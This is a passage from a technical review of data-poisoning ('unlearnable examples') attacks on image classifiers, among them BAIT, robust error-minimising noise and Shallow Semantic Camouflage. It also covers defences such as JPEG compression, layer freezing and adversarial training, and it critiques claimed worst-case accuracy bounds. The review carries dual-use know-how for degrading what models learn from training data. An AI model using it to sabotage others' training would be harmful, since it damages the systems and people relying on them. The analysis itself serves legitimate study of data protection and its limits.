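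Liu and colleagues found that blur raised contrastive accuracy on Transferable Poisoning from 38.61% to 80.03% and left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged at 91.25%. They give the learner as SimCLR in the caption, but all five undefended figures for poisoned data match BYOL's in their main results, and only the clean figure, 91.18%, is SimCLR's. The defended figures also look more like BYOL's. For example, the learner reached 82.09% on TUE with Cutout, whereas SimCLR reached 47.46% on TUE without any defence and 49.6% with Cutout when Wang and colleagues tested it. The learner was therefore probably BYOL throughout, with one clean figure copied from the wrong column, but blur removed most of the poison's effect whichever learner was used.

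### Adding a level to the optimisation

A poisoner who expects adversarial training can include it when making the noise. Robust error-minimising noise does this by adding a maximum to the usual objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{\|\delta_i^a\|_\infty\le\rho_a}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\delta_i^a),\,y_i\big).$$

The noise $\delta_i$ must keep the loss low even after the trainer adds the change within $\rho_a$ that raises the loss most. The poisoner sets $\rho_a$ below $\epsilon$, since otherwise the trainer could cancel the noise.

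In 2024, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, argued that this surrogate never becomes robust in the way an adversarially trained model does, because its training inputs are too similar to those of ordinary error-minimising noise. They changed the order of the levels. For each batch, their method does the following:

1. Keep the surrogate fixed and use PGD to find noise within 8/255 that lowers the loss.
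2. Add that noise to the images, then use PGD again to find a change within 4/255 that raises the loss.
3. Update the surrogate to lower the loss on the images with both changes.

The last two steps are ordinary adversarial training on poisoned images, so the surrogate goes through what the trainer's model will go through. Step 3 also includes a penalty on the surrogate's predictions for *clean* images,

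$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f_\theta(x)_k-\frac1K\Big)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, the penalty is 0.09 when the surrogate puts all its probability on one class and 0 when it gives every class 10%. It pushes the surrogate towards guessing on clean images, which is the outcome the poisoner wants.

This brings clean images back into the objective, but a real trainer's objective has no such penalty. The surrogate is therefore worse on clean images than it would be if trained without it, and the poisoner has to hope that the noise alone will lead the trainer to a similar model. The Return Favor Attack relied on a similar assumption and mostly failed.

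Here the hope was largely justified. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training with different radii:

| Trainer's radius | Clean data | Error-minimising noise | Robust error-minimising noise | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.93 | 12.71 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 30.00 | 14.71 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 30.04 | 15.38 |
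| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 31.75 | 15.51 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 48.16 | 23.12 |

The radii stop at half the poisoner's budget. Wang and colleagues used a radius of 8/255, which lets the trainer cancel the noise entirely, and their supervised model reached about 80% accuracy or higher on every poison they tried. Training at this larger radius lowers accuracy on clean data by a few more points.

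Leaving some images clean also weakens this noise. When a fifth of CIFAR-100 was clean, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 58.91% accuracy using the whole mixture and 44.79% using only the clean fifth, so the protected images added 14 points.

The new maximum ranges over small changes to an image within a single learner's training procedure, unlike the one in the $K$-learner problem, which ranges over learners. It therefore represents that single learner more accurately but adds no others to the set. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SimCLR still reached 88.6% accuracy on data poisoned with robust error-minimising noise.

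Fang and colleagues also made their noise with four different surrogates and trained five networks on each version. Their CIFAR-100 results, all with adversarial training at 4/255, show how much an average can hide:

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Wide ResNet | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.67 | 45.82 | 46.45 | 45.52 | 48.59 | 44.61 | 48.59 |
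| ResNet-18 | 55.05 | 23.00 | 21.47 | 52.25 | 20.14 | 34.38 | 55.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 52.57 | 26.17 | 29.38 | 52.19 | 25.91 | 37.24 | 52.57 |
| DenseNet-121 | 38.15 | 34.70 | 34.46 | 37.84 | 32.30 | 35.49 | 38.15 |

ResNet-18, the default surrogate, gives the lowest average accuracy but the highest maximum, which is the poisoner's worst case. A VGG-16 trained on data with that noise reaches 55.05%, only two points below its accuracy on clean data. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the average is one point higher but the worst case is 17 points lower. On CIFAR-10, switching to DenseNet-121 lowers the worst case from 72.42% to 63.38%, although it raises the average from 34.26% to 60.15%. A poisoner can therefore make progress on the min-max problem by comparing a few surrogates and keeping the one with the lowest maximum.

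### Starting from pretrained weights

Most people who train an image classifier download a network already trained on ImageNet and continue training it on their own pictures, rather than starting from random weights. This is called fine-tuning.

*When Priors Backfire* tests poisons against this trainer. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 84.10% accuracy after fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10. It reached 61.82% when the data contained error-minimising noise, 74.46% with robust error-minimising noise and 82.72% with Transferable Unlearnable Examples. When the same network started from random weights, its accuracy with these three poisons was between 10.67% and 16.42%.

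The proposed explanation is that a pretrained network already has features that distinguish cats from lorries, so it can learn to predict the label from the picture's content at least as quickly as from the shortcut. Two experiments support this. When the experimenters replaced pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy on the poisoned data fell steadily. The weights of a pretrained network also moved about as far during training on error-minimising noise as on clean data, whereas those of a network trained from scratch on the noise moved much less.

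The trainer in these tests reached only 84.10%, while other groups get about 94% from a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 without any pretraining. The learning rate of 0.001, or using a network built for large photographs on tiny ones, probably held the model back. A more careful trainer might also recover more from the poisoned images.

The poisoner can respond by using a pretrained surrogate too. This substantially improved only robust error-minimising noise, with which the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 56.08%. Accuracy was 59.84% with error-minimising noise and 82.65% with Transferable Unlearnable Examples.

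### BAIT

*When Priors Backfire* proposes a different objective, called BAIT. Each class has one perturbation, so $\delta^i$ is the noise for class $i$. The poisoner solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i)\big],\qquad i\neq j .$$

BAIT's constraint describes ordinary training, where cat images carry cat noise and the label "cat". In the outer problem, the poisoner puts dog noise on a cat image and requires the network to predict "dog". That noise has to override what the image shows, whereas error-minimising noise only has to support the correct label, which a pretrained network can often find without it.

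The algorithm starts from a pretrained surrogate and zero noise, and repeats these steps:

1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy for one step on images with the noise of their own class and their true labels.
2. Put the noise of another class on each image, and adjust the noise so that the copy predicts that other class.
3. Train the surrogate itself for one step on images with the updated noise of their own class.

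The copy lets the poisoner look one training step ahead, which is a very short form of unrolling. A generator network produces the noise for each image, and the poisoner averages this noise within each class.

The chosen wrong class gets harder over time. For the first 30 epochs on CIFAR, it is the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one. For the next 30 it is random, and for the last 30 it is the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. The first stage alone reduced a fine-tuned ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 23.68%. Adding the second stage reduced it to 20.60%, and using all three reduced it to 14.40%.

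Results on other backbones (the pretrained networks that the trainer fine-tunes) are also strong:

| Data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 84.10 | 86.48 | 88.39 | 87.17 |
| Error-minimising noise | 61.82 | 57.54 | 80.90 | 63.31 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 82.72 | 85.68 | 87.67 | 86.30 |
| Game Unlearnable Examples | 23.17 | 71.42 | 45.77 | 72.31 |
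| BAIT | 14.40 | 14.82 | 22.14 | 20.32 |

The BAIT row reports results for four different poisons, each tested on the same backbone that served as its surrogate, so the highest number in the row is not a worst-case accuracy. A separate experiment kept the poison fixed, and BAIT noise made with a ResNet-18 outperformed competing poisons on seven other pretrained networks. The three vision transformers among those networks resisted poisons best. For instance, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 90% under Transferable Unlearnable Examples.

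The noise also works when the surrogate and the trainer's network have different pretraining. Noise made with a surrogate pretrained on ImageNet held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20.58% for a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and to 9.75% for one pretrained on SVHN. A surrogate with random weights did almost as well on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 22.83%, compared with 20.77% for the pretrained surrogate. The wrong-label objective therefore seems to matter much more than the surrogate's pretraining.

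#### Could a trainer remove it?

All images of a class carry the same BAIT noise, so averaging them may expose it. The average poisoned cat image is the average clean cat image plus the cat noise. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 63, so the sampling error in an average of 5,000 images is less than 1, while the noise can be as large as 8. The average clean cat image should be smooth, so any fine pattern in the average is probably noise, and the trainer can subtract it from every image. Broad tints would be harder to find, because the trainer doesn't know the true average colour of the cat images.

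Another candidate is the orthogonal projection from *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, which removes the directions in pixel space that best predict the labels. Wang and colleagues cite it as effective against class-wise attacks. *When Priors Backfire* reports no test of averaging or projection on BAIT.

The BAIT paper tests JPEG compression. At quality settings from 90 to 30, the fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed at or below 20.41%. It rose to 27.48% at quality 20 and 68.08% at quality 10, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed at quality 10. The paper treats the quality 10 result as an extreme case because the images are visibly damaged. But a trainer who only wants an accurate classifier can accept that damage, so BAIT's worst-case accuracy is at least 68.08%.

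The BAIT experiments include no contrastive learner. Class-wise noise that He and colleagues made with a contrastive loss held three contrastive learners to about 60% accuracy. BAIT uses cross-entropy instead, so SimCLR may reach much higher accuracy on BAIT-poisoned data.

BAIT remains more effective than competing methods when some images are clean. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 clean, fine-tuning on the mixture gave 71.88% accuracy, compared with 67.57% on the clean tenth alone. The BAIT images added about four points, while images poisoned with Transferable Unlearnable Examples added 15.

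### Freezing the early layers

A trainer can also keep some pretrained layers frozen and train only the others. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tried this with the four blocks of a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Poison | From scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40 | 93.42 | 90.54 |
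| Error-minimising noise | 18.47 | 43.15 | 64.93 |
| Neural tangent attack | 11.83 | 14.57 | 67.12 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.25 | 24.83 | 45.76 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91 | 12.41 | 79.27 |

Freezing the early blocks helps the trainer far more than freezing the late ones. But the comparison doesn't include a pretrained network with every layer trainable, so it can't separate the effect of freezing from that of the pretrained weights. On error-minimising noise, full fine-tuning in *When Priors Backfire* had already reached 61.82%, close to the 64.93% in this comparison.

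Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute the effect to filtering. They compared each layer's features for a clean image and its poisoned copy. In a network trained from scratch on the poison, the features became less similar in deeper layers. In the frozen early layers of a pretrained network, their cosine similarity stayed above 0.98, so very little of the noise reached the layers the trainer was updating. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while the noise has relatively more at middle and high frequencies, so layers that learned from photographs respond weakly to it. On this account, freezing the early layers has an effect similar to blurring the images.

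To test the idea, they pretrained networks with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which pushed those layers to capture the content of the image. Giving these classifiers more weight made the poisons less effective. Accuracy after training on data poisoned with error-minimising noise rose from 66.47% at the lowest weight to 80.57% at the highest. This fits the explanation, but early layers that recognise objects better would help the trainer even if they filtered nothing.

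#### Shallow Semantic Camouflage

Their own attack is meant to get noise through such layers. It trains the surrogate on perturbed images with an extra penalty,

$$\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{Gram}\big(g_{\theta_s}(x+\delta)\big)-\mathrm{Gram}\big(g_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)\big\|_F^2 ,$$

where $g_{\theta_s}$ is the early part of the surrogate and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the early part of a frozen reference network. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of feature channels responds together, which describes the texture of an image. The penalty keeps the surrogate's early responses to a poisoned image close to the reference network's responses to the clean one. After a few such training steps, the poisoner takes a PGD step on the noise to lower the cross-entropy, and resets the surrogate.

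The penalty acts on the surrogate's weights and affects the noise only indirectly. The noise has to lower the loss through early layers that behave like those of a pretrained network.

A ResNet-18 with early layers frozen at ImageNet weights reached 32.96% accuracy when trained on this poison, compared with 46.88% on the best competing poison. On the same poison, accuracy was 22.68% with Tiny-ImageNet weights and 38.27% with CIFAR-100 weights. Among four architectures with ImageNet weights, VGG-11 had the highest accuracy, at 42.17%. The specially pretrained networks raised accuracy to as much as 55.29%.

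In these tests, the poison also worked better when the poisoner knew the trainer's weights. Using a pretrained surrogate with some layers frozen held accuracy to 28% when the trainer had the same ImageNet weights, but accuracy was 45% or higher when the trainer's weights came from other training runs.

No published test compares Shallow Semantic Camouflage with BAIT directly. BAIT's 14.40% applies to a trainer who fine-tunes every layer, so it isn't directly comparable to Shallow Semantic Camouflage's 32.96%. *When Priors Backfire* froze one block at a time and found that BAIT stayed relatively effective with an early block frozen, while Game Unlearnable Examples lost much of their effect. Neither paper tried a trainer who freezes the entire network and fits only a linear classifier. In that case the poison can't damage the features, and the learner comes close to one that ignores its training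 images.

### Other tasks

The trainer may want something other than a classifier. Ye and colleagues used the Taskonomy dataset to train one network on four tasks at once: recognising the type of scene, finding keypoints, estimating depth and segmenting the image. They poisoned the images with error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise and a method that changes a single pixel. None of the poisons did much harm.

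Part of the reason is simple. Noise that identifies the class of a scene says nothing about how far away each pixel is. Ye and colleagues add that the tasks pull the shared weights in different directions, so noise that lowers one loss may not lower another. They support this with a measure of how much the training loss can change when the weights $\theta_l$ of one layer move slightly:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon_w}\big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_l)\big| ,$$

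where $\epsilon_w$ limits the size of the move. In a classifier trained on error-minimising noise, this quantity is low for most layers, and the network soon stops learning. In the multi-task network, it followed different courses for different tasks.

Ye and colleagues also propose this measure as a better test of unlearnability than accuracy, because it doesn't depend on the task. But the two can give very different results. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, five of their six poisons held accuracy to 5% or less, which an owner would surely count as a success. Yet by their measure, the networks trained on those poisons had more learnable parameters than one trained on clean data.

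BAIT gives a more encouraging result on segmentation. The experimenters made the noise for classifying CIFAR-10, added it to Pascal VOC, a set of larger photographs, and trained a segmentation model. The scores are the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of their combined area:

| Object | Clean images | BAIT | UnSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 80.9 | 40.0 | 30.5 |
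| Bicycle | 35.6 | 49.0 | 16.4 |
| Bird | 84.4 | 60.4 | 58.6 |
| Boat | 65.8 | 44.6 | 19.1 |
| Bottle | 74.7 | 53.5 | 40.4 |

BAIT halves the score for aeroplanes but raises it for bicycles. Noise is unlikely to make bicycles easier to learn, so the clean and poisoned runs may not be fully comparable. UnSeg, a generator designed for segmentation, lowers all five scores, each by more than BAIT does. Even so, the model trained on UnSeg's images keeps more than two thirds of the clean score for birds.

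## Can a bound on the worst case be proved?

Testing gives only a lower bound on a poison's worst-case accuracy, because the next learner may do better than all the tested ones. An upper bound needs a proof that covers every learner in some set. Researchers have published several such proofs, but so far each either covers networks that a real trainer is unlikely to end up with or bounds something other than accuracy on clean images.

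### Certified learnability

In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Xue and colleagues look for an upper limit on the accuracy of all networks whose weights are near those of a surrogate trained on the poisoned data. They work with weights instead of modeling the training algorithm because every learner ends with a set of weights.

Let $A(\theta)$ be the clean test accuracy of a network with weights $\theta$. If the poisoner adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, accuracy becomes random, and its $q$-quantile is

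$$h_q(\theta)=\inf\{t:\Pr[A(\theta+\varepsilon)\le t]\ge q\},\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

With $q=0.9$, at least nine in ten noisy copies have an accuracy of $h_q$ or less. The theorem limits how much this quantile can rise when the centre of the noise moves from the surrogate $\hat\theta$ to another point $\hat\theta+v$, at most a distance $\eta$ away:

$$h_q(\hat\theta+v)\;\le\;h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta),\qquad \bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big),$$

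where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The right-hand side is the *certified learnability* of the poisoned data.

The proof relies on the heavy overlap between two noise distributions with nearby centres, which means that networks that are rare in one cannot be common in the other. For $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, $\bar q$ is about 0.994. So if 0.6% of the surrogate's noisy copies exceed 14% accuracy, at most 10% can exceed that accuracy after the centre moves by 1.

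To compute the bound, the poisoner does the following:

1. Train the surrogate on the poisoned data, adding noise to its weights during training so that it learns to tolerate noise.
2. Make 1,000 noisy copies of it and measure the clean accuracy of each.
3. Sort the accuracies and take the one at quantile $\bar q$, moved up slightly to allow for sampling error.

At the largest radius, this gives nearly the highest of the 1,000 accuracies. With that many copies, $\eta$ can't exceed about $1.3\sigma$, and a hundred times as many copies would only double this limit.

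The poison is error-minimising noise, with one perturbation per class. The poisoner optimises it while adding random noise to the surrogate's weights. At a radius of 1, the published certificates for a ResNet-18 are 13.72% on CIFAR-10, 1.52% on CIFAR-100 and 1.61% on a hundred ImageNet classes, all close to the accuracy of random guessing.

The published figures include an adjustment that makes different surrogates easier to compare. Without it, the CIFAR-10 certificate is 14.40%. For ordinary error-minimising noise, the adjusted certificate is 9.02% and the actual one is 13.74%. The surrogate itself has an accuracy of 14.68%. It can exceed the upper bound because the theorem applies to noisy copies of the surrogate, and heavy noise makes most copies less accurate.

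### Which networks does the certificate cover?

The guarantee holds with 90% probability for a network drawn at random from the noise, but a trainer's network isn't drawn this way. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise of 0.8 in each one puts almost every draw at a distance very near $0.8\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}$, or about 2,650, from the centre of the noise. The certified radius of 1 only describes how far that centre can move.

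Wang, Xue and colleagues argue that networks from separate training runs still fall inside the certified set. They trained ten networks on the poison and found that corresponding weights differed with a standard deviation of only 0.01. But over 11 million weights, this adds up to a distance of about 33, far more than 1 and far less than 2,650. Gaussian noise could in principle produce any weights, so the cloud contains these ten networks, but for the same reason it also contains every network trained on clean data.

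Certifying clean data would be a useful check, but no one has published such a certificate. Adding noise of 0.8 to every weight of an ordinary, accurate network would probably reduce it to guessing. The method would then give a certificate of about 10% for perfectly learnable data. Wang, Xue and colleagues know that excessive noise lowers the certificate, so they train the surrogate to tolerate it. They also treat a higher certificate as tighter, because it means that the search has found more accurate networks.

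Their *recovery attack* finds such networks directly. The attacker fine-tunes a poisoned network on a small set of clean images while keeping its weights within a distance $\eta$ of their starting values. With 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on error-minimising noise from about 10% to nearly 80%.

With a fifth of the clean training set, the attack raised the accuracy of the noise-tolerant surrogate trained on the new poison only from 10.68% to 12.98%. But when Wang, Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the same poison in the ordinary way, the attack raised its accuracy from 11.62% to 72.37%, with most of the recovery within a distance of 1. The certificate of about 14% around the surrogate therefore doesn't hold around a network that a trainer would have.

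Changing the learner can defeat the poison without any clean images. Adversarial training reached 85.03% accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10, against 84.97% on clean data. Fast AutoAugment, which chooses augmentations automatically, reached 35.33%, and Mixup reached 24.66%. Wang, Xue and colleagues treat the networks trained with these methods as outside the certified set, and they didn't test contrastive learning. A certificate also applies to only one architecture, because another architecture, such as a ResNet-50, has a different list of weights.

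In their 2026 review, Zhang, Xia and colleagues, who include two of the certificate's authors, write that the certificate may greatly underestimate the accuracy a trainer can reach. They add that nobody knows how to steer training into the certified set without controlling the training. A trainer who wants an accurate model has no reason to steer it there. The review's new guarantee is for models that have undergone certified unlearning, a procedure for removing data from a trained model, so it depends on the model holder's cooperation.

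### Maximising Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, look for a limit that holds for any classifier. The *Bayes error* of a distribution is the lowest error rate that any classifier could have on it:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_c p(c\mid x)\big].$$

If 70% of the pictures with a given appearance are cats and 30% are dogs, the best guess is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time.

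The true probabilities are unknown, so the poisoner estimates them from nearby images:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}(y_j=c)\,s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)},\qquad s(x_j,x_i)=e^{-\|x_j-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how far away an image can be and still count as near. PGD then changes the images within the budget to raise the estimated Bayes error, mostly by moving each one towards images of other classes. For photographs, the distances are between ResNet-18 features instead of pixels.

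If the steps are small enough, the estimate is guaranteed not to end up lower than it started. However, the proof requires a gradient that changes smoothly, and the maximum over classes has kinks. The convergence result for the estimate is also of little use with the 512 features of a ResNet-18, because halving $\sigma$ can require $2^{512}$ times as many images to keep the same error bound. Even if two classes overlap completely in one network's features, another network may still separate them.

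Even with a perfect estimate, the main problem would remain. The Bayes error of the *poisoned* distribution limits accuracy on poisoned images, but the owner cares about accuracy on clean ones. Suppose one pixel value is 104 in every cat image and 96 in every dog image. With a budget of 8, the poisoner changes the value to 96 in 40% of the cat images and to 104 in 40% of the dog images. If the images are otherwise uninformative, the Bayes error rises from 0% to 40%. But most images with a value of 104 are still cats, so the best classifier for the poisoned data still labels them as cats and gets every clean image right.

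*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses two classes that differ strongly in one feature and slightly in many others. The strong feature averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, and each weak feature averages $+0.01$ and $-0.01$, all with a standard deviation of 1. One of the paper's poisons flips the sign of each weak feature's average, which changes each weak feature by only 0.02.

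With 10,000 weak features, the Bayes error is 7.9% both before and after poisoning, because the distance between the classes doesn't change. But the best classifier for the poisoned data has 50% accuracy on clean data, down from 92.1%. Another poison triples the weak features, which lowers the Bayes error to 0.08%. Clean accuracy still drops, to 89.7%. A change in Bayes error is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for harm.

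On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Sun and colleagues raised the estimated Bayes error from 5.65% to 24.53%, which would still allow about 75% accuracy on the poisoned images. A ResNet-18 trained on those images reached only 28.12% accuracy on clean images, so most of the harm must come from something other than the higher Bayes error. Moving images towards the features of other classes probably works partly like adversarial poisoning. Four other architectures reached between 18.14% and 30.54%. Error-minimising noise did more damage to the ResNet-18, which reached 20.50% in the same tests.

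The new poison is more impressive when half of the data is clean. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise raised accuracy to 92.51%, while adding it with the new poison lowered accuracy to 69.68%. A trainer who can detect and remove the poisoned images would still get 91.16%.

Adversarial training reached 74.5% accuracy when every image was poisoned, so the worst-case accuracy is at least that high. Other groups get about 85% from adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10. If the settings were similar, the poison still lowers the accuracy of adversarial training by about ten points, more than most poisons do. The experiments include no contrastive learner.

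### Adversarial training limits what anyone can prove

Tao, Feng and colleagues also prove that, for any poison within the budget $\epsilon$, a classifier's error on clean images is at most its error on the poisoned images under attacks of up to $\epsilon$, because such attacks can undo the poison's perturbations.

This leads to a lower limit on the worst case. Any image within $\epsilon$ of a poisoned image is within $2\epsilon$ of the clean one, so

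$$R(f,\mathcal{D})\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\epsilon}(f,\mathcal{D}')\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{adv}}^{2\epsilon}(f,\mathcal{D}),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary error rate of classifier $f$, $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ its error under attack, $\mathcal{D}$ the clean distribution and $\mathcal{D}'$ the poisoned one.

Suppose some classifier keeps 40% accuracy on clean images under attacks of up to 16/255. It then has at least 40% accuracy on images with any 8/255 poison under further attacks of up to 8/255. A trainer who finds the classifier with the lowest error under such attacks on the poisoned data therefore gets at least 40% accuracy on clean images. If the set of training algorithms includes this trainer, no proof can put the worst case below 40%. Real adversarial training finds the best classifier only approximately and from a finite sample, so it may fall short of 40%.

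### The trainer can wait

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that poisoning can't protect people's photographs for long. It describes a game in which users release newly perturbed pictures each round and the trainer keeps all the pictures from earlier rounds. Once somebody finds a training method that defeats the old perturbations, the trainer can apply it to the old pictures and ignore the new ones. A better poison helps only pictures that haven't been released yet. Faces change slowly, so a model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still recognise the person at 30.

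They tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools for perturbing photographs before uploading them, on over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each test, they perturbed all of one celebrity's training pictures. The recogniser used a pretrained network to turn pictures into features and gave each new picture the name of its closest match. With the WebFace network, the error rate was 8% for unprotected people and between 55% and 77% for protected ones.

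A trainer who can run the tools doesn't have to wait. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used them to perturb pictures of half the celebrities, then fine-tuned WebFace on both the clean and the perturbed versions. The fine-tuned model recognised protected people as well as unprotected people. They also trained a detector that found perturbed pictures with 99.8% precision and recall. A similar detector for the Bayes-error poison would let a trainer discard the harmful half of a mixed dataset.

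For a trainer who simply switches to a newer network, the results were more mixed:

| Tool | Released | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | Effective only against WebFace, the network it targeted |
| LowKey | January 2021 | Effective against the standard face networks, including MagFace, but not a fine-tuned CLIP |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Effective against several older networks, but not MagFace or the fine-tuned CLIP |

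These results are weaker evidence about the future than they first appear, because much of the failure is ordinary failure to transfer between models. MagFace came out in March 2021 and CLIP in January 2021, so neither was newer than Fawkes 1.0, and the first Fawkes failed against networks that already existed. In a separate, more direct test of the effect of time, adversarial examples made with ImageNet classifiers available in 2015 fooled other classifiers of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones. However, those examples were test images rather than training data.

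The evidence that users can't repair pictures they have already released is stronger. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on the network it targeted when it perturbed all of a person's pictures. When half of them carried the older Fawkes noise instead, the error rate was only 6%.

Later work has improved the poisons without answering the argument about timing. Li and colleagues describe a continuing contest between new poisons and new ways to defeat them. New poisons can help people who have yet to release their pictures, but not those who already have. Zhang, Sun and colleagues conceded in 2025 that an owner can't change poisoned data after release. Compression, diffusion purification and pretrained weights have since recovered much of the accuracy lost to many poisons, as one would expect from the argument about timing.

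Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested one possible defense against trainers who study a public tool. Each user's perturbations could depend on a secret random choice, so that a model trained to resist one user's perturbations wouldn't resist another's. They left the design of such a tool as an open problem and noted that a trainer could still wait for better networks.

The argument is a prediction about progress, though, not a proof that every poison will fail. It also depends on old data staying valuable. This is true of faces, but an owner whose data goes out of date within a year may need only a year of protection.

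### Assumptions that would make a bound meaningful

One option is to specify the learner completely. He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UTOPIA*, do this for tables of data with two classes. Their trainer fits a linear classifier by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and the clean and poison features lie in perpendicular directions. Let $\kappa$ be the largest variance of the poison features divided by that of the clean ones. They show that the weights on the clean features shrink at least as fast as $1/\kappa$, and that accuracy on clean data is at most

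$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sigma\kappa}\right)$$

if Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ disturbs the weights. The constant $c$ depends on the clean data and the penalty. As $\kappa$ grows, the bound falls to 50%, which is guessing.

This result depends on the noise, and the bound rises to 100% as $\sigma$ approaches zero. The classifier chooses a class by the sign of a weighted sum, and a clean record has no poison features, so only the clean weights determine its class. Dividing all of them by a thousand leaves every sign the same, so small weights alone do no harm. Even for such a simple learner, the bound is meaningful only with evidence that real training disturbs the weights by as much as the theorem assumes.

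For neural networks, repeated training could give a modest but useful bound. Suppose an owner trains one fully specified learner on the finished poison 90 times, with new random initial weights each time, and no run exceeds 45% accuracy on the clean test set. The owner can then be 99% confident that fewer than 5% of all such runs would exceed 45%, because $0.95^{90}$ is just under 0.01. Repeating this for five learners gives at least 95% confidence that all five bounds hold. At the earlier estimate of 20 hours to train supervised learning and four contrastive learners once, all 90 rounds would take about 75 days.

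This bound concerns clean accuracy, and its randomness comes from training instead of from noise added to a surrogate. It does not cover learners that were not tested. To cover a range of settings, such as all learning rates between 0.1 and 0.5, the owner would also need to show that accuracy changes only slowly between the tested values.

A bound near chance is possible only if the set also excludes trainers who have a good pretrained network or enough clean images of the same classes. The set must also exclude adversarial training, or include it only with a radius too small to undo the perturbations, unless the owner accepts a bound above the limit that adversarial training imposes. The owner cannot check any of these conditions after release, so they are assumptions about what trainers have and how much effort they will make.

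Finally, the set of training algorithms needs a date. An owner could reasonably claim protection against a list of methods available in December 2026, but a claim of protection for ten years would have to cover methods that don't exist yet.
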